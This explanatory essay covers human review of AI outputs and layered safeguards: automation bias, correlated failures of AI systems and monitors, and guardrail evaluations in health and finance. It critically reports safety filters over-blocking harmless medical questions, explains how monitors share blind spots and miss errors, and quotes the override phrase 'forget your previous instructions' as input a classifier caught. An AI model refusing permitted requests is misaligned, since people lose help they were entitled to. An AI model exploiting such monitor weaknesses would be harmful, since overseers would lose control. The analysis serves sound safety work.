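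An AI's explanations may be less help in catching its errors than people hope. Stein cites a 2023 study in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also explained its answers, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They identified most of the fabrications, and cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any fabrications that none of them noticed.

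It is not clear how much of this problem is specific to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers students' work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them that either a person or an AI had given it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 participants were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed it came from an AI. But Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If people defer to any confident adviser, replacing the AI with a junior colleague would not remove the problem.

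Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why the doctors gained so little, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person can only improve on the AI's output.

### Time, rare errors and lost skill

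Reviewers need enough time to read each case. In the mammogram experiment, they took 25 seconds to read a case with no prompts from the AI and 34 seconds when there were four or more. If the hospital in the X-ray example allows six minutes for each of its 1,000 weekly referrals, it needs 100 hours of reviewers' time a week, or about three full-time staff. If it lowers the AI's coverage to 60%, the same staff will have 90 seconds for each referred X-ray.

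Errors are hard to notice when they are rare. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that searchers miss a larger share of targets as the targets become less common. About 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. If an AI correctly cleared half of the women, the share among the rest would still be only 0.8%. Wolfe left open whether radiologists would search as if cancer had become much more common.

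Reviewers become less careful as an AI becomes more accurate, because they learn that checking is usually a waste of effort. Stein calls this "learned carelessness" and argues that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage once people have stopped checking it. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed someone else had checked.

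Referral should make reviewers less careless, since errors are more common among the cases the AI refers. In the X-ray example, 6% of referred cases are errors, compared with 1% of all cases. The reviewer also knows that the AI was unsure. By contrast, Adelard points out that a wrong but highly plausible output may give an operator no sign that anything is wrong.

People who rely on AI may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This is early evidence that AI may erode skill, but not proof, because the study covered 1,443 procedures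 without a control group, and a change in patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

If the effect is real, people will be less able to take over when the AI is unavailable. Referral could also take away the routine cases that teach junior doctors what normal looks like, so they would start with the hardest ones.

Stein recommends several countermeasures for nuclear safety reviews that would suit other fields:

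- For the most serious decisions, a reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.
- Staff do some of their work without AI, to keep up their skills.
- Managers plant known errors among the AI's outputs and record how many the reviewers catch.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, also advises radiologists to read the image before seeing the AI's output. This protects them from being led by the AI but loses some of the time it was supposed to save, so Stein would reserve it for findings where a mistake would matter most.

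Planted errors are especially useful because they let an organization measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and staff must be able to remove them before they affect a patient.

### How many errors remain

The AI makes 100 errors on the 10,000 X-rays (1%). Referral sends 60 of these errors to reviewers, who correct 80% of them, or 48. The reviewers miss the other 12 and never see the remaining 40, which leaves 52 errors, or 0.52% of all X-rays. The error rate falls by nearly half rather than by 80% because the reviewers see only 60 of the 100 errors.

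| Arrangement | Errors referred | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 referrals, reviewers correct 80% | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| 1,000 referrals, reviewers correct all | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 1,000 referrals, reviewers correct 40% | 60 | 24 | 76 |
| 4,000 referrals, reviewers correct 80% | 90 | 72 | 28 |
| 4,000 referrals, hurried reviewers correct 50% | 90 | 45 | 55 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 40 errors, because they don't see the cases that aren't referred to them. Referring more cases helps only if the reviewers can keep up. In the last row, the hospital refers four times as many X-rays as in the first row but ends up with slightly more errors.

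The totals in the table also leave out right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. Of the 1,000 referred X-rays, the AI was right about 940. If reviewers changed 2% of those to wrong answers, the total would rise by about 19 errors, from 52 to 71. If they changed more than about 5%, the review would cause more errors than it corrected. A hospital therefore has to measure how often reviewers correct errors and how often they introduce them. It should also follow up some of the cases where the AI was confident, to find out how many errors referral misses.

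### The regulators' dispute over human review

Financial regulators spent much of 2026 arguing about how far to rely on human review. Banks are starting to use AI agents that make payments or trades in many small steps, too many for a person to approve each one. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough, but Breeden suggested that AI might need its own rules.

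Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had made a similar complaint in February. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* describes regulators who go further than Breeden's remark about agents and warn that checking individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before using AI.

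The Financial Stability Board's draft gives human review a larger role. It suggests that one or two people approve an agent's transactions above a certain value, and that firms restrict agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to make the payment. It also says firms should investigate reviewers who approve everything. But it accepts that machines may sometimes have to do most of the monitoring, as long as firms and individuals remain accountable. The Bank of England still keeps "a human somewhere in the loop" when it uses AI, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*.

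Breeden objected to reviewing *all* actions and the Financial Stability Board proposes to review some, so they disagree less than they first appear to. Human approval makes most sense for a few large payments that would be hard to reverse, and little sense for thousands of small ones, which a reviewer would soon approve without checking. Knight Capital's router sent millions of orders, many of which would have looked unremarkable individually. Because small payments can add up, a rule that a person must approve payments above £10,000 also needs an automatic limit on the total.

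Even when someone is responsible for the whole process, nobody may look at the particular decision that harms a person. The Financial Stability Board lists one remedy, a right for customers to appeal decisions such as a refused loan. Appeals are useful against wrongful refusals, which customers have a reason to contest, but less so against wrongful approvals, because a customer given a loan they can't repay may not notice the error until much later.

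### Who takes the blame

Critics of human review also object that the reviewer is often there to take the blame. Suppose a bank has an employee approve 1,000 AI loan decisions in an eight-hour shift. The employee has about 29 seconds for each, which is too little time to read an application. When a decision is wrong, the bank can blame the employee who approved it, although the employee had no realistic chance of catching the error.

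Doctors may be liable whether they follow an AI's recommendation or reject it. Sánchez explains that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has begun receiving claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites.

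Removing all responsibility from the reviewer would probably make reviews worse. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer automation-bias errors, while only having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Stein therefore wants the person who approves an AI's finding to be accountable for it.

Blaming an employee for missing an error is fair only if the employee could have done something about it. The Financial Stability Board's test is whether people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and an employee with 29 seconds per loan has little ability, even if the job description grants the authority. The managers who chose the workload and the referral threshold had far more control over how many errors got through. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by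 the end of 2026 on the accountability of senior managers for harm caused through AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Records of how often reviewers caught planted errors would help to settle such cases. If a bank's tests had shown that its reviewers caught only 40% of errors at that pace, its managers could hardly blame an employee for missing one.

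## How much risk several safeguards remove together

A hospital whose reviewers miss too many of an AI's errors can add a second safeguard, such as an automatic monitor. If the monitor and a reviewer each miss 1% of the AI's dangerous outputs and fail independently, only 1 dangerous output in 10,000 gets past both (0.01 × 0.01). Independence means that the reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss an output that the monitor has missed. In practice, both often miss the same outputs, so more than 1 in 10,000 get through.

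### Cases that are hard for both

Suppose 1 in 30 of the dangerous outputs is subtle, and each safeguard misses 30% of the subtle ones and catches all the others. Out of 30,000 dangerous outputs, 1,000 are subtle. The monitor alone would miss 300 of these, or 1% of the total, and so would the reviewer alone. When both are used, the reviewer misses 30% of the 300 that the monitor missed, so 90 outputs get past both, whereas multiplying the two 1% miss rates would predict three.

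The monitor and the reviewer don't influence each other in this example. They fail together only because some cases are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on this effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two average failure rates, then

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller were writing about methods of producing software, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive the same formula for two particular systems. If ρ is the correlation between the two systems' failures, the covariance is

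ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two safeguards each have a miss rate of 1% and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00297. Adding the product of the miss rates, 0.0001, gives a joint miss rate of about 0.31%, roughly thirty times the 0.01% expected if the misses were independent.

| Correlation | Dangerous outputs that get past both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
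| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even at a correlation of 0.3, the second safeguard stops more than two-thirds of the outputs that the first one misses, so it may be well worth having. The covariance can be negative if the cases that are hard for one safeguard are easy for the other. The pair would then do better than independent safeguards, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this for a real system.

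Engineers sometimes try to make up for possible dependence between safeguards by using cautious failure rates. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes a real protection system with two parts, either of which could act alone. The system's engineers multiplied failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 to claim one failure in a million demands, believing that both figures were pessimistic enough to offset any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo are sceptical, because cautious estimates for each part do not show how often both fail together.

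Even a small doubt about whether two safeguards fail independently can dominate the estimate of how often both will fail. Suppose each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and an assessor is 90% sure that they fail together no more often than independent safeguards would. The worst possibility in the remaining 10% is that they always fail together. The cautious estimate of joint failure is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than the 1 in 1,000,000 found by multiplying the two failure rates.

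### Do different authors make different mistakes?

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Yet when Knight and Leveson combined the versions in groups of three and took the majority answer, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) puts the usual gain from diverse conventional software at one or two orders of magnitude and treats the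 gain from machine-learned components as an open question.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial screening. On 429 inputs in a million, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs, from different agents and in all three languages, made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

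Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one of the 48 programs caused 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so most of the gain came from outvoting that one program. Voting helps much less when two of the three programs make the same mistake.

Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Programs from different models failed in more varied ways than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

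Models that answer questions also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that raises an alarm when two models disagree, because models that give the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other.

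Some published correlations exaggerate how much models share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so surprising events push every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

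### What AI safeguards have in common

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists things that an AI that writes software and an AI that checks it may share, from training data to the requirement they work to. Most of that list carries over to a medical AI and its monitor, with sensors and records added:

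| What they share | How both could fail | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from records of adults and misjudge a child's dose | A rule from clinical guidelines |
| Base model | Both are adaptations of one general-purpose model and have its blind spots | A different model or, better, conventional software |
| Sensors or records | Both use the same wrong body weight | A second measurement |
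| Supplier | One faulty update reaches both | Separate suppliers and update dates |
| Requirement | Both enforce a limit that is too high | A limit that other experts derive from the hazard analysis |

A company that buys its AI and its monitor from different suppliers addresses only some of the items in this table. The suppliers may have trained on much the same public data or license the same model. Ghanem points out that they could still satisfy IEEE 1012, a verification standard that defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), replacing one agent's model with a different one reduced the correlation between failures in all six comparisons. Whether the replacement came from the same vendor or another made no consistent difference, but the experiment included only one of each.

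Even very different models fail together if they rely on the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared telemetry as examples. If three models vote on whether a pump is overheating and all three use readings from the same broken thermometer, the vote adds almost no protection.

Ghanem proposes a simple way to measure the dependence between the AI's failures and the monitor's. A company plants errors unrelated to its AI and records the share that the monitor misses, then records the share of the AI's own errors that it misses. If the monitor misses 5% of the planted errors and 20% of the AI's own, the ratio is 4, whereas independent failures would give a ratio of 1.

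The three runway monitors were close to independent. Given how each performed alone, independent monitors would together have left a residual hazard of about 10.0%, and Dario and colleagues measured 10.5%. They take this as evidence that different kinds of monitor complement each other. However, a monitor that rejected images at random would also be independent of the others, and the distribution monitor did little better than random rejection on ordinary images. Independence between safeguards is therefore useful only if they are also good at catching errors.

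### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply one system's chance of failing on demand by another's chance of containing a dangerous design fault, without assuming that failures are independent. The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hardwired and so much simpler that engineers can ask how likely it is to contain any dangerous design fault.

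"Perfect" here means that the simple system will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. It can have harmless flaws, but it must do what safety requires, even if that differs from its written specification. Littlewood and Rushby leave out worn or broken hardware, which engineers can analyse separately.

Let *f* be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and *q* the chance that the simple system is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

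1. The pair fails only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. If the simple system is perfect, this can't happen.
3. If the simple system is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex system does.
4. The pair's chance of failure is therefore at most the chance that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, which is *f* × *q*.

The last step can multiply *f* by *q* because *q* is the chance that the simple system is imperfect, and imperfection is a permanent property that doesn't depend on how difficult a demand is. Once *f* and *q* are known, learning that the simple system has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that the complex one will fail on a given demand. The chances that each system fails on a demand couldn't simply be multiplied, because a difficult demand can defeat both.

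If the complex system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. This figure averages over the engineers' uncertainty about whether the simple system is perfect. There is a 99% chance that the pair never fails and a 1% chance that it fails on up to 1 demand in 1,000.

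### Doubt about the two numbers

In practice, assessors have to estimate *f* and *q*, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor can't tell whether the developers understood the problem well. If they did, *f* is 0.0002 and *q* is 0.002. If they didn't, the values are 0.0018 and 0.018. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is 0.0000164, 64% higher than the product of the averages.

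Littlewood and Rushby deal with linked doubts by setting aside a probability, *C*, that some shared problem defeats both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *f* × *q*

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common-cause failure. This value doubles the result in the example to about 2 in 100,000. It also limits the gain from improving *f* and *q*. If engineers reduced both to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000.

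An alternative is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *f* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *q* is too, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. This bound holds even when the doubts are linked, but 85% confidence is low for such a strong claim.

The least well supported number is usually *q*. Littlewood and Rushby think values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible for a simple system that engineers have analysed and tested thoroughly, though they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. A single dangerous failure in the final tests would invalidate the claim.

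*Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that the argument can mislead when it is used to learn from experience. Step 3 assumes that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. This is cautious when setting a bound beforehand, but it implies that the simple system must be perfect as soon as it catches one failure. That conclusion is absurd, because catching one failure is weak evidence about all the others. The problem matters for AI because the AI may fail often, which gives its monitor many chances to catch a failure and be wrongly judged perfect.

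### False triggers

A monitor can also act when nothing is wrong. Let *f* now be the AI's rate of dangerous errors per hour, and *q*₁ the chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss some of them. Let *q*₂ be the chance that it has a fault that causes false triggers, and *g* the hourly rate of false triggers if it does. Ignoring parts that the AI and the monitor share, Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the risk per hour is

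*c*₁*fq*₁ + *c*₂*gq*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of a missed error and *c*₂ the cost of a false trigger. Shared parts, such as a sensor, add their own failure rate to each half of the formula.

Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both 1 in 100, and a monitor with the second kind of fault triggers wrongly once in 100 hours. Missed errors then occur at most once in 100,000 hours and false triggers once in 10,000. If a false trigger only stops a factory cart, the monitor is well worth using. If it makes an aircraft dive and is as dangerous as a missed error, the monitor reduces the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and false triggers account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

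### Using the bound with an AI

The argument does not depend on how the complex system works, so that system can be an AI. Engineers need a credible estimate of how often the AI makes dangerous errors (*f*), based on tests that match the conditions of use. If those conditions change, *f* changes too. Engineers also need a monitor simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect, and a safe response for it to trigger.

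The cap on the hospital's dosing adviser is a good candidate because it only compares two numbers. The AI recommends a dangerous dose 1 time in 1,000. Suppose all of these are overdoses, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the cap has a fault that could let one through. The bound is then 1 in 100,000 recommendations. But the cap and the AI both take the patient's weight from the same record. If a wrong weight makes both fail once in 10,000 recommendations, that shared cause adds ten times as much risk as everything else in the calculation. The hospital would gain more from reweighing patients than from improving the AI or the cap.

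The AI and the safeguard are easiest to keep separate in a plant that already has an independent safety system. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, suggest adding the AI to such a plant's ordinary controls, with a monitor that returns control to the old software when necessary. The safety argument then stays almost the same, as long as the new parts can't interfere with the safety system. But an AI that triggers the safety system more often than the old controls did would still raise the risk, as with the extra reactor trips in the turbine example.

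Without a separate safety system, the monitor and the old software have to keep the plant safe by themselves, as in the Simplex architecture. Engineers must also show that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old software. Even a perfect monitor doesn't satisfy step 2 if the old software it hands over to can't keep the plant safe.

The bound is also misleading when the monitor checks the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset part of the electronics because it was receiving roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates physically implausible, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so checking its code against that specification would not have exposed the problem.

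A requirement can also become wrong after installation. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes tests of a learned controller behind a "shield", a monitor that uses the braking distance to decide when to intervene. Collisions occurred when the brakes were weaker or the mass was greater than the shield assumed. Updating those assumptions eliminated the collisions, although the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

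Littlewood and Rushby advise engineers to choose what a monitor checks based on the hazards of the whole system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

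This argument can't show that a learned monitor reduces risk. If tests show that a neural network misses 1% of dangerous outputs, it is certainly imperfect, so *q* is 1 and the bound is just the AI's own error rate. Using the 1% miss rate as *q* would again assume that the monitor and the AI fail independently. The same applies to a language model that checks another language model, and to a simple braking rule that relies on a neural network to detect obstacles, because the detection is imperfect even though the rule may be perfect. Such monitors can still remove a lot of risk, but to find out how much, engineers have to return to the covariance and measure how often the monitor misses the AI's own errors.

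## Guardrails for language models and AI agents

Software can cap a drug dose because a dose is a number, but it can't compare a language model's free text with a maximum. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to change a booking or make a payment. Many of the safeguards for these systems are also learned models, so someone has to measure what they miss.

Free text has no simple safe region. "Drink the second half of the laxative at 3 a.m." is correct advice for a patient whose colonoscopy is at 9 a.m. but wrong for one whose colonoscopy is at 3 p.m., so the sentence can't go on a list of safe or unsafe outputs.

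Guardrails also lack a reliable measure of whether a claim is false. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues analysed 3.4 million prompts across 20 language models. Safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language.

Language models and agents also have few trusted fallbacks. The usual one is to refuse or to tell the person to call the hospital. That is fine for a routine question about food, but it may be dangerous for someone who has taken too many tablets and can't get through on the phone. Stopping an agent can leave a job half done, for instance if it has cancelled an appointment but not yet booked the new one.

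### One request through a hospital assistant

Suppose a patient writes to a hospital's assistant on Tuesday evening: "My colonoscopy is on Friday at 9. Can I eat spinach tonight, and can you move me to 3 p.m.?" In its instructions, the hospital forbids leafy greens from five days before the procedure and tells patients to drink half the laxative the evening before and the other half six hours before the procedure.

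| Step | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Software confirms the patient's identity, and a classifier looks for emergencies and off-topic text | An emergency in unusual words gets through |
| Retrieval | A search finds the approved instructions | The search returns instructions for another procedure |
| Generation | The model drafts "No spinach until after Friday" and proposes the new time | The draft doesn't mention that the second half of the laxative moves from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. |
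| Output check | A second model compares the draft with the instructions | The second model finds no contradiction and misses the omission |
| Permission check | Conventional software confirms that the booking is this patient's and that 3 p.m. is free | The software has no rule about laxatives |
| Action | The booking system moves the appointment | The patient follows the old timetable |
| Log | The system records the message, the draft, the checks and the change | Nobody reads the record before Friday |

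The patient may still arrive badly prepared even if every check passes. The log can't prevent this, but staff can use it to find the mistake and contact other patients whose appointments were moved.

Real products use parts of this sequence. The mental health chatbot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* checked both users' input and the model's replies. A classifier trained on labelled examples identified off-topic input, including gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions", and the chatbot steered those users back to the conversation. Medical systems can also remove details that identify patients, such as record numbers and zip codes, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*.

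SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour* adds operational limits: a maximum waiting time for each call to the model, a maximum number of retries, and a "circuit breaker" that stops calling the model when too many calls fail. These limits are easy to test because they don't depend on what the text means.

The safeguards in the sequence limit different things:

| Safeguard | What it can limit | What it cannot limit |
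|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Exact words, formats, amounts and identities | The same hazard in other words |
| Classifier model | Text similar to the harmful examples it learned from | Plausible advice that happens to be wrong |
| Grounding in documents | Invented or outdated facts | Omissions, misreadings and the wrong document |
| Second model as judge | Errors that the second model can recognise | Errors that both models make |
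| Formal check against a written policy | Actions that break a rule software can decide | Missing rules, mistranslated rules and questions of judgement |

### What filters miss in real patients' messages

The best test of the input check comes from Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*. They took 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing any AI output and found a hazard, such as a possible overdose or a complication of pregnancy, in 165 of them. The researchers then ran 13 tools on the same messages, including these:

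| Tool | Hazards caught (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835 harmless messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 10 (6%) | 32 (2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 (2%) | 10 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 (30%) | 237 (13%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 (32%) | 252 (14%) |
| Simple word-based classifier | 160 (97%) | 1,665 (91%) |

The language models had instructions to put safety first and escalate when in doubt, but even the best of them missed two-thirds of the hazards. The word-based classifier's apparently excellent result is misleading because it flagged 91% of all messages, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 91% of the hazards.

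Basu and colleagues decided beforehand that a tool working without a physician should catch at least 80% of hazards and clear at least 80% of harmless messages. No single tool met this standard, and neither did any of 217 voting schemes or 156 two-stage combinations. The most balanced single tool caught about 59% of hazards and cleared about 59% of harmless messages.

A filter can still be of some use when clinicians review the messages it flags. One setting of the word-based classifier caught 85.5% of the hazards and sent 73% of messages to a clinician. Sending clinicians every message flagged by at least two of the 13 tools caught 94% of the hazards, but clinicians had to read 88% of the messages. Of the 244 messages they would not have seen, 10 (4%) contained a hazard. This was about half the rate among all messages, so a message flagged by at most one of the 13 tools was only weakly indicated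 to be harmless.

The tools saw one message at a time, and these patients used emergency departments far more than most Medicaid patients do, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. But the study shows that scripted tests can overstate how well a filter works. On 41 cases that physicians had written, Claude caught 81% of the hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 85%. Real patients wrote more simply, and 59% of their messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. A hospital that relied on the scripted test would have expected its filter to miss about one hazard in five, but the filter would have missed about two in three in real patients' messages.

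### Filters that block too much

Guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, do much better when the harm is in the request itself. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 medical questions that a model should refuse or redirect, such as requests for help with poisoning somebody. They also used 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam. The smallest version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of the harmful questions and 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 46.0% of the harmful questions and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

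Which is better depends on how common harmful questions are. Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 100,000 questions a year and 100 of them are harmful:

| Filter | Harmful questions blocked | Harmful questions missed | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99 | 1 | 7,393 |
| OpenAI moderation | 46 | 54 | 200 |

Only about one in 76 questions blocked by Llama Guard would be harmful. That may be acceptable if blocked patients reach a nurse within minutes, but if they get no help, the filter itself creates a hazard.

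Li and colleagues also measured how blocking affected the quality of answers. They put Llama Guard in front of a small Llama model that gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the harmful questions. The filter cut this to 0.1%, but the model's score for safe helpfulness, which rewards answers that withhold dangerous details and still offer sound guidance, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The filter had replaced nearly all the refusals that offered guidance with blank ones, which are much worse for a suicidal person who needs to be pointed towards help.

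A filter can also pass the question to another model. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguard sent requests that seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safeguard rerouted 243 of 500 common health questions (48.6%) and cut off the answers to another 21 partway through.

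The two percentages measure different things, since most sessions have nothing to do with health. No one confirmed that each question was harmless, though most appear to be. The safeguard rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" and let through the same question about high blood pressure. It rerouted 32 of the 36 questions about cancer.

Rerouting is a degraded mode, but much milder than refusal, because Opus 4.8 may well have answered the question properly. Adiniaev and colleagues did not record whether it did. The 21 truncated answers rightly worry medical readers more, because a patient who receives only the first half of an answer may never see the warning in the second half.

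### A filter built for the wrong industry

Companies often assume that the general filter they buy covers their own risks. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for eight fields, including finance. They collected rules from official documents, such as a report by the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and had language models write texts that broke each rule and similar texts that complied. The financial texts covered topics such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering.

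Of 19 filters, IBM's Granite Guardian (the 3B version) caught the most financial violations, 86%. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 53%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 0.0%. Azure's filter may still be working as intended, because a filter built to detect abuse or violence isn't designed to flag a polite request for help with insider trading.

A newer version of a guardrail model can catch fewer violations than the one it replaces. Llama Guard 2 caught 83% of the financial violations, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 49%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 61%. A bank that installed each new version without testing it on its own rules would have lost protection without warning. The test texts were synthetic, so a bank should expect different figures on real customer messages.

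### Giving the model the right document

Retrieval ranks at the bottom of York's levels, and a study of colonoscopy advice helps explain why. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) put the hospital's complete instructions into the prompt, as a perfect search would. Language models played both the patient and the assistant. Medically trained raters then checked 50 conversations for each of four assistants.

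All four models made harmful errors, defined as those that could spoil the preparation, break a rule about medication or fasting, or get the procedure cancelled. OpenAI's o3 made them in 10 of 231 answers. Many of these errors were omissions, such as failing to mention that the patient needs a driver. Grounding gives a model the facts but doesn't ensure that it passes on the ones a particular patient needs.

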